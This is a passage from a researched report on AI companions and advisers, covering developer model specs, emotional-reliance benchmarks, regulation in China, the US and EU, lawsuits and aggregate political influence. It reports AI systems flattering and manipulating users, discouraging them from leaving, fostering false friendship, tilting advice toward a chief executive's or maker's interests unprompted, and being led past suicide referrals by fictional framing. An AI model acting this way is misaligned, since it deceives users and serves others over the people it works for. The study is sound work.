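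OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both use them in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic. It also commits to not letting anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or to undermine human autonomy.

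In October 2025, OpenAI made explicit that its models should respect and support users' real-world relationships (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a rule against "other objectives", under which a model should aim to benefit the user, not to raise revenue or keep people on the site when this does them no good.

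Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more space to reasons and leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to avoid even white lies. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* quotes the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know.

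Anthropic treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. This is a good test for what an AI companion says when a user tries to leave. The hint in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would hardly work if the companion added that it was only trying to keep the user online.

Both companies would have the chatbot listen to the nurse at midnight and take an interest in whether she has anyone else to talk to. OpenAI's ranked rules should make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test. Anthropic's approach should handle unforeseen situations better, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when Claude has broken a rule.

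Both documents also have gaps in their coverage of other products. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI gives outside developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. A companion app that refuses too many requests may well lose users this way, but one that uses the hint is less likely to, because the hint keeps people talking and drives hardly anyone away.

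### Do the models comply?

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect its rules, and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says that Claude may not always live up to the document's ideals. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, attributes part of the difficulty to the way training generalises deliberate design decisions, sometimes with results nobody intended.

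OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance. Its automated grader rated 97 per cent of replies from the October 2025 version acceptable, compared with 50 per cent from the August version, which is a 94 per cent drop in unacceptable replies. Clinicians who rated 507 replies found a smaller improvement, with 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. These results don't contradict each other, because the comparisons used different older models. But across OpenAI's mental-health tests, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the 97 per cent score mostly shows that the model meets OpenAI's definition of an acceptable reply.

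OpenAI also estimated that unacceptable replies of this kind fell by about 80 per cent in real use, and said it would test every future model for emotional reliance before release. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* concentrates on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, which are related to dependence but are not measures of it.

Outside researchers' tests of companion-like behaviour have produced less favourable results. In *INTIMA* (2025), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite gave four models 368 prompts based on what people write about their AI companions. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour and found it in 48 per cent of cases on average. Meta's Llama 3 70B encouraged a false sense of friendship in response to 97 per cent of the prompts designed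 to test for that.

*HumaneBench* (2025), from the group Building Humane Technology, tested 15 models under different instructions. About two-thirds of them turned harmful when told to disregard users' well-being. The developer of a companion app could give a model such an instruction without users seeing it.

Language models did most of the grading in these outside tests too, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested. The tests also penalize some replies that a lonely user might reasonably welcome. None of the tests, including OpenAI's, measures whether users became less dependent or saw more of their friends.

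### Reminders and a less human style

Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine helps those who have forgotten or never knew, and there seem to be few of them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone already knew, and a prominent label didn't make the chatbot less persuasive. The Replika user who feared for their companion also knew. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that reminders may even hurt. Someone who feels that nobody else listens to her may feel lonelier each time she is reminded that her only confidant isn't a person. This is an argument rather than a trial result, but it is plausible enough that companies should test reminders on users who are attached to their chatbots before relying on them. Telling people about the chatbot's aims looks more promising, since reading its hidden instructions halved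 its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

A less human style removes some of the social cues that people respond to. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, distant models created less desire for AI companionship than warm ones, which is good evidence for this approach. A less human style may also make models more accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, found that models they had trained to be warmer made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often. However, users lose the small, brief lift in mood that warm models gave. Changing the style also doesn't fix the content, since sycophantic advice had the same effects in a neutral tone in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

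### Friction, limits and referral

Deliberate friction delays an AI's help so that people use their own judgement first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who had an AI adviser for choices about food. They followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first or wait for the AI's suggestion than when they simply saw its explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that optimised for satisfaction would remove those designs. A chatbot could ask the nurse to list her own reasons for leaving before it discussed the clinic, but if she was upset at midnight, she might feel that she was being tested.

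Limits on session length should leave more time for sleep and other people, though the evidence is mostly indirect. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites a trial in which people who cut their social media use to 30 minutes a day became less lonely and depressed over three weeks, and people who gave up AI assistants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment became slightly less lonely. A limit would not prevent manipulation within a session, since the hint worked after five minutes. It could also cut someone off in a crisis or send them to an app with no limit. OpenAI instead suggests breaks during long sessions, but its announcement gave no figures on whether people take them.

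OpenAI also trains its models to refer people to friends, family or professionals. In its example, a user says he prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to the good things people give, not replace them. It then asks what makes talking to it easier. The question might help the user understand what he is missing, but it also encourages him to continue the conversation.

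Referral makes sense because a friend or doctor can do things that a chatbot can't. OpenAI's figures show that its model now refers users to other people more reliably, but not whether users contact them. Some users also bypass referrals; one did so by presenting his suicide plans as a fictional story. A person who has just confided something for the first time may feel dismissed if she is given a phone number. Referral also works less well for users who have nobody to call, as is often the case for the loneliest.

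### Feedback on accuracy

People can adjust how much they rely on an adviser if they learn how often it is right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this feedback helped students resist a consistently wrong adviser but left them vulnerable to one that had built up a perfect record. Feedback is therefore a poor defence against a system that is usually right and occasionally misleading.

The model could instead express doubt about particular answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI. When it expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. This depends on the model expressing doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong, because users will learn to ignore doubts attached to every answer. Neither kind of feedback helps much in the nurse's midnight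 conversations, where there is usually no correct answer.

### Notice before an ending

Advance notice of a shutdown gives people time to say goodbye, save their conversations and find other support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that when companies launch a companion, they also publish a plan for what happens if it shuts down. The plan might include insurance to keep the service running, a way to move the companion elsewhere or a promise to release its code.

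No trial has compared users who got notice of a change with users who didn't, so the case for notice rests on the distress that sudden changes have caused. Notice may prolong the distress, as the sadness in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests. Keeping an old model available costs money, and releasing its code would let people go on using a companion that its maker had withdrawn for being harmful. A company might reasonably promise months of notice for an ordinary replacement and keep the right to withdraw a dangerous model at once.

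### Whose choice is it?

These remedies interfere with an adult's choices to very different degrees. A rule against manipulating a user who says goodbye barely interferes, since she has just said she wants to leave. She also remains free to do as she likes if a chatbot must answer honestly about being a machine, or if a company must give notice before closing the service. A cap on hours or a ban on romantic conversation takes away something she may want, so it needs a much better justification.

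*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes the conflict in terms of first-order and second-order agency. A smoker who wants a cigarette now may also want to stop wanting cigarettes, and someone who hands him one serves only the first desire. A companion that is always available may do the same to a user who wishes she spent her evenings differently. But many users have no such wish. If a user has thought about it and likes her midnight conversations, a developer who shortens them for her own good is replacing her judgement with its own, and the evidence so far shows small average effects. The case for restriction is stronger with children, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

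One compromise is to let users set limits for their later selves, like Alice's ban on unhealthy food in Carroll and colleagues' example. The app could make the nurse wait a day before removing a limit, except in emergencies.

Fiction is a harder case. An adult who picks the "possessive boyfriend" has asked for jealousy, much as a reader chooses a novel about it, and a companion that cheerfully wished her a good evening would spoil the story. A developer could let the character sulk during the conversation but have the system drop the role when she says she has to go. Some users would object to the interruption, but that would be a minor drawback, because users should be able to leave a conversation as easily as a reader can close a novel.

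## What do current laws require of AI companions and advisers?

A company whose chatbot manipulates users into staying when they say goodbye has little reason to stop unless a law makes it. The laws passed so far mostly protect children, try to prevent suicide, or require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. China's rules also regulate how a companion treats adults who are attached to it.

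### China's rules on human-like services

In April 2026, five Chinese government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued interim measures on human-like AI services. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research fall outside the measures if they don't involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures are unlikely to apply to companies based abroad.

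Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 forbids providers from making a service whose goal is to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Article 8's ban on excessive catering seems to require actual damage to relationships, which even large trials have struggled to establish. Article 10 may be easier to enforce, since a regulator could use a company's internal targets as evidence.

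The measures also contain more specific duties:

- **Leaving.** If a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct her by continuing the conversation.
- **Reminders.** Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them prominently if they show signs of excessive dependence. They must also remind anyone who uses the service continuously to watch the time, once every two hours.
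- **Emergencies.** Providers must collect details such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. They must intervene and notify that contact if the user is clearly in danger of suicide or is suffering a serious financial loss.
- **Data.** Providers need consent to share conversations with third parties, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in them, unless the law provides otherwise.

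The nurse's midnight conversations would rarely last two hours, so she would seldom see the time reminder. There is also little evidence that reminders help people who are already attached. The emergency rule could save lives, but she might confide less if she knew the company might ring her sister.

Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also provide a minors' mode with time limits, and let parents block characters and restrict spending. They must give elderly users guidance and prominent safety warnings.

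Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures define their main concepts poorly and use too simple a test of who is vulnerable. They would consider users' mental state, which makes sense because a middle-aged widower may be more vulnerable than a cheerful 75-year-old. However, a company would probably have to examine people's conversations more closely to assess their mental state. 董 and 汪 would also separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, which matters when one company builds a model and another turns it into a companion.

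Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities before launching a human-like service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have submitted the assessments.

*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) reports that three of China's main AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, responded to the measures by suspending customised AI agents, including romantic partners and recreations of dead people. The measures ban virtual partners only for minors, but the companies may have found it simpler to withdraw the agents than to check ages and meet the other duties. Adults who were attached to those agents will have lost them, and the measures require companies only to give notice when they stop a service.

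### California and New York

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice assistants.

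SB 243 requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must send a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. The law doesn't specifically address emotional dependence in adults.

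California Governor Gavin Newsom rejected a stricter bill on children in 2025, but signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It replaces the duties that SB 243 gave operators towards users they know are minors with a much longer list, most of which will apply from 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating romantic interest, flattering a child out of proportion to the context, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging a child from taking breaks. By default, a child can use a companion for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Independent auditors must check compliance in an initial audit, due by the start of 2029 for existing companions, and every two years after that.

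New York's first companion law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of these things: remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance are exempt. Operators must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. At the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours, they must also state that the user isn't talking to a human.

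Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, Article 48, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, which includes nearly every chatbot. With minors, a chatbot may not claim to be alive, to have human emotions or to have a personal relationship with the user. It also may not use flattery or emotional appeals, present outputs as its own opinions, or use what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

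Some of these bans are very broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, an AI tutor might break the memory rule by taking into account that a student was anxious about exams last week. California's rule on flattery is easier to apply because it allows praise that fits the context.

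The laws for minors affect adults too. In California, operators must either determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. New York lets operators offer the listed features only if they have established by a permitted method that the user isn't a known minor. If the nurse refused an age check, she might get a chatbot that didn't remember her troubles the next day. She wouldn't necessarily have to show identification, because New York's interim rules require at least one method that either avoids government documents or keeps her anonymous to the operator.

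Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) mentions similar laws in Georgia, Oregon and Washington.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not define a companion. Two of its provisions apply to companions and advisers alike.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. A regulator must also prove that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban applies when a system exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation and significant harm is likely, but it doesn't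 list loneliness by itself as one of those vulnerabilities.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article gives almost no protection to the nurse who writes to an AI at midnight, because she already knows it is one.

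### Who can enforce these laws

| Law | In force from | Enforced by | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and closure of the service |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
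| California SB 1119 | 1 January 2027 (most duties from 1 July) | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents, for some duties | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits |
| New York Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| New York Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $25,000 per violation, plus damages and repayment of profits |
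| EU ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU disclosure duty | 2 August 2026 | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

China's fines apply where no other law sets a penalty, and they are tiny for a large company. If a company negligently broke SB 1119 and affected 10,000 children, a California court could impose up to $50 million in penalties, more than 1,600 times China's maximum fine. The Chinese authorities' main threat is closing a service. A right to sue also matters, because an injured person doesn't have to wait for an official to act. But SB 243's right to sue does little for someone complaining that she became dependent on a chatbot, since she has to show that the operator broke one of its few duties under the law.

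### Allegations, settlements and findings

The clearest official finding against a companion company concerns data protection. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka lacked a legal basis for processing users' data, gave them inadequate information, and had no effective age checks even though it said it excluded minors. The authority had blocked the service from using Italians' data in 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The 2025 decision did not establish that Replika had made anyone dependent.

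In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Earlier that year, campaign groups had asked it to investigate Replika, alleging deceptive advertising and a design that encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints.

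Families have also gone to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others. They did not publish the terms, and a settlement doesn't decide whether the allegations were true. By then, Character.AI had stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters.

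The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. Other families have brought similar suits.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The suits rely on general consumer protection laws, so the states don't have to show that ChatGPT is a companion. In an earlier letter, 42 attorneys general had warned companies that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might violate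 such laws, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*.

### Product liability

Many of the families' suits use product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries caused by a defective product. A product may be defective because of its design or because it lacked adequate warnings. In many American states, a person who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This resembles the demanding standard in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, which compares a companion with a more responsibly designed one. The manipulative goodbyes would be fairly easy to challenge this way, because a neutral farewell is obviously feasible and would cost little to provide.

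A court first has to accept that a chatbot is a product. Companies may argue that it is a service, or that its replies are speech protected by the First Amendment. In Garcia's case, a federal judge refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims. She treated Character.AI as a product for the claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was speech. She did not decide whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

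Causation may be the hardest part to prove, for the same reason it is hard to study. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already in despair, and a single case has no control group. Long transcripts help because they can show what the chatbot wrote just before a user acted, but they can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

Lawmakers have removed or proposed to remove some legal defences. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains that, since January 2026, defendants in California can no longer avoid liability by claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Mondaq's *Federal And State Regulators Target AI Chatbots And Intimate Imagery* describes a US Senate bill that would deny generative AI the protection of Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.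 It is doubtful that Section 230 protects a chatbot's own replies even without the bill, because the company's system wrote them.

The EU has revised its product liability law to count software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage. The new rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

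Product liability law offers little remedy for bad career advice. If the nurse takes a worse job on the chatbot's advice, she loses money and perhaps some happiness, but these laws mainly compensate people for injury and damaged property.

### A duty of loyalty

Some lawyers think AI companies should have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. A lawyer must put the client's interests first, avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest and keep confidences. The law imposes these duties because clients have to reveal private matters to someone who knows more than they do and whose work they can hardly check. The nurse is in much the same position with her chatbot.

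In 2016, Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed a similar idea for online companies that collect personal data, which he called "information fiduciaries". Applying this duty to chatbot companies would fill a gap in product liability. If the chatbot recommended the clinic because the clinic had secretly paid the company, the company would have broken its duty even if the job turned out well. A court could make the company give up the payment without asking how much the nurse had lost.

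Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a business based on advertising cannot easily be loyal to its users as well. Their objection is strongest against a vague duty of loyalty imposed on a company that keeps the same business model. Legislators could avoid some of the conflict by specifying what loyalty forbids, such as taking secret payments for recommendations.

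Loyalty also requires some view of the user's interests. If a year of conversation has led the nurse to prefer the chatbot to her sister, a loyal company would have to decide whether to serve her old preferences or her new ones. Lawyers face this choice less often because a client usually arrives with a definite problem, such as a divorce. A duty of loyalty therefore suits advisers better than companions. None of the laws in the table creates such a duty, though China's ban on making dependence a goal of the service comes close in one respect.

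### Three cases

The laws apply very differently to a companion that discourages its user from leaving, a general assistant that becomes a friend, and an adviser that quietly favours its maker's politics. Courts have had little time to interpret these laws, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Law | Discourages leaving | Becomes a friend | Favours its maker's politics |
|---|---|---|---|
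| China's interim measures | Yes | Probably | Rarely |
| California SB 243 | No | Yes | No |
| California SB 1119 | Children only | Children only | No |
| New York Article 47 | No | Doubtful | No |
| New York Article 48 | Minors only, for some tactics | Minors only | Minors only, if framed as its own opinion |
| EU AI Act | Only if significant harm is likely | Disclosure only | Only if deceptive and significant harm is likely |

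**A companion that discourages leaving.** Only China protects adults with a rule written for this situation. SB 243 and Article 47 cover the companion but don't regulate what it says when someone leaves. Article 48 would forbid a companion to beg a minor not to abandon it, because that is an emotional appeal. It would less clearly forbid the companion to hint that it has one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people talking longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. SB 1119's ban on discouraging a child from taking breaks applies more clearly to this hint. Under the EU's ban, a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, and a minute or two of extra conversation would hardly qualify unless it was part of a longer pattern. American regulators could also try general consumer protection law.

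**A general assistant that becomes a friend.** Whether a law covers such an assistant depends on whether it defines companions by what a system can do or by what its maker designed it for. California's SB 243 uses capability, and CalMatters (2025) names ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot it covers. The nurse's chatbot would count even though she first used it to look up a notice period. Under New York's Article 47, its maker could argue that it had designed and marketed the chatbot mainly for efficiency and research, or that the chatbot never asks about feelings unprompted. Article 48 closes this gap for minors by exempting research and efficiency tools only if they can't respond on other topics. China exempts work assistants unless they provide continuing emotional interaction, but its measures don't explain how much a service must provide to lose the exemption. Even where a law covers the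 nurse's chatbot, it may do little for her. Under SB 243, she would get a referral in a suicidal crisis, but no help if she merely stopped ringing her sister.

Suppose a chatbot quietly favours its maker's politics by answering questions about a proposed tax accurately but always leaving out the arguments its maker dislikes. Article 48 would stop it from telling a 17-year-old "I think this tax is unfair", because that is an opinion framed as its own. The article would not stop the chatbot from listing five arguments against the tax and one in favour, which is more deceptive. The EU's ban might apply if the maker did this deliberately, but a regulator would have to identify the decisions that changed and the significant harm that followed. China's ban on psychological manipulation covers only human-like services and harmful decisions. The same Chinese measures also forbid content that goes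 against "socialist core values" and require training data to conform to them, so they impose a political slant of their own.

An American law against slanted chatbot answers would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because officials would have to decide which political views a company may favour. A July 2025 federal order avoids part of this problem by requiring ideological neutrality only of language models that government agencies buy. For other models, a law against deception may be more workable. If a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while instructing it to favour one side, the FTC or a state could challenge the advertising without deciding which side was right. Without such a promise, a company would usually be free to slant its chatbot's answers.

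## Is trust-based influence over society a separate governance problem?

Almost no law prohibits a chatbot from giving five accurate arguments against a tax and one in favour, even if millions of people consult it. Legislators could perhaps fix this by adding a clause to existing laws, or it may be a new kind of problem that needs its own institutions. People who write about AI and trust often assume the problem is new without explaining what would make it new.

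A problem deserves separate treatment if it has its own cause, existing rules don't cover it, and it needs a different remedy. Email fraud doesn't qualify, because it comes from the same greed as postal fraud, is already illegal, and is remedied by catching the fraudsters. Antibiotic resistance qualifies because each prescription may be right for the patient and break no rule against bad medicine, yet together the prescriptions breed bacteria that the drugs no longer kill, so somebody has to limit the total. Trust-based influence would likewise be a separate problem if individually acceptable conversations were harmful in aggregate.

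### Influence without a false statement

Suppose the nurse's region is about to vote on a tax to fund public hospitals, and she asks her chatbot what to think. It could steer her by choosing which true facts to mention. Laws on fraud and advertising mostly cover false or misleading claims, so they would rarely apply.

People may not notice this kind of steering. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted towards it.

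The slant doesn't have to be deliberate either. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments with immediate costs and later returns for a fictional company. The models tilted their recommendations towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. Similarly, in July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model had worked out who made it and looked up its maker's views.

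Existing rules therefore miss a good deal, but the cause is hardly new, since newspaper editors have always chosen which facts to print. The remedy differs a little, because people can find this slant only by comparing many answers, not by checking one for errors.

### Influence that nobody else sees

If a newspaper campaigns against the hospital tax, its rivals can read the articles and reply, but nobody else reads the nurse's conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot also writes a new answer for each user, so her neighbour can't discover the slant by asking the same question to see what she was told.

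Targeted advertising on social media raised a similar problem, and some platforms responded by publishing libraries of the political ads they carried. These libraries work because an ad has a buyer and fixed content, which a conversation with an AI system lacks. Election laws that require labels on paid political messages also don't apply when nobody has paid and there is no separate message to label.

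Privacy is a problem here mainly because it hides what a single company is doing through its AI in a great many conversations at once. Friends also talk politics in private, and few people want the government to listen, but a person's friends don't all get their opinions from the same company.

### Trust that carries over to other subjects

The nurse came to trust the chatbot through conversations about notice periods and sleepless nights, and she may therefore trust what it writes about hospital finance.

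Most regulators cover a single subject. A medical regulator deals with medical advice, a financial regulator with investments and an election authority with campaigns. None of them is responsible for a source that earns trust in one field and uses it in another. Professional rules partly cover this for people. For example, if a doctor pressed patients to vote a certain way during appointments, her professional body would probably object.

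This would be the most distinctive cause, because newspapers and search engines don't comfort people. It also has the least evidence. No experiment has yet measured how much an AI companion changes the political views of someone attached to it, and warmth did not increase persuasion in the single conversations that Yazan and colleagues studied.

### One adviser for a million people

The strongest argument for governing trust-based influence separately concerns scale. Suppose a million people each ask an adviser about the hospital tax, and their support for it is measured from 0 to 100. An adviser's error is the difference between a person's support after the advice and what it would have been after accurate and balanced advice. Some errors raise support and others lower it.

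Let n be the number of people, s the standard deviation of each error (its typical size), and r the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the sum of the errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², because each person contributes s² and each ordered pair of people contributes rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

If a million people each ask a different friend, the errors are roughly independent, so r is about 0. One friend exaggerates the waste in hospitals, another exaggerates the waiting lists, and across the region the mistakes mostly cancel. With s at 10 points, the average error has a standard deviation of 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points.

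If they all ask the same chatbot, their errors have a common source. With r at 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is 5 points, which is 500 times as large. Even with r at 0.01, it is 1 point. Adding more people doesn't help, because that shrinks only the term (1 − r)/n and leaves r unchanged. Each person still faces a typical error of 10 points, so a regulator who examined conversations one by one would see no difference between the friends and the chatbot.

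These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true value of r. They also describe only unintended influence. If a company deliberately tilted every answer by 3 points in the same direction, the average would move by 3 points regardless of r.

One change can affect a whole AI service at once. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Users noticed within hours because the replies were absurd. A change that made answers about taxes slightly less favourable to one side would have been much harder to notice.

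### The case that this is an old problem

Every mass medium has raised fears of this kind. According to a study for the Council of Europe, described in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, manipulative practices have always existed, but AI has made them more powerful.

Broadcasters also give one message to millions. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2007 that Fox News had raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the American towns where it arrived early. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson raised alarm about search engines by reporting experiments in which biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. Results for social media have been less alarming. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked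 ones for three months around the 2020 American election. This changed what people saw but had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

History therefore gives some reason to expect smaller effects than people fear. But small effects can matter, since George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

A popular chatbot differs from a broadcaster because it reaches millions of people in private conversations. Search results and social media feeds are the best precedent because they come close to this combination of scale and privacy. But a page of search results shows the nurse several sources side by side.

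People may also be less wary of chatbot owners' influence than of media owners'. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports a Reuters Institute survey of 26 countries in which 70 per cent of people thought media owners had undue influence on the news, and as many thought the same of politicians. Readers who believe this can discount what they read. It is less clear that chatbot users allow for the influence of a chatbot's owner.

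### How much the law already covers

If a political party secretly paid for slanted answers, rules on advertising and elections might apply. Consumer law might also apply if the company had promised neutrality. Privacy law limits how a company can influence the nurse using what she has confided. Competition law can restrain a dominant company that shuts out rivals or buys them.

None of these laws covers a company that takes no payment, makes no promise, uses nobody's personal data and treats every user alike, but whose chatbot favors one side on the hospital tax. Competition authorities usually look at prices, quality and exclusion, not at whether a dominant company's product is politically slanted. The gap is narrow, but when a million people consult the same chatbot, the effects of a uniform slant don't cancel out.

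The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent for a remedy. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services as a whole create for elections and public debate. Legislators wrote it for platforms, so it applies awkwardly to private conversations with a chatbot, but it shows that a law can address aggregate effects without requiring that any single post be at fault.

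### Doubts about the size of the effect

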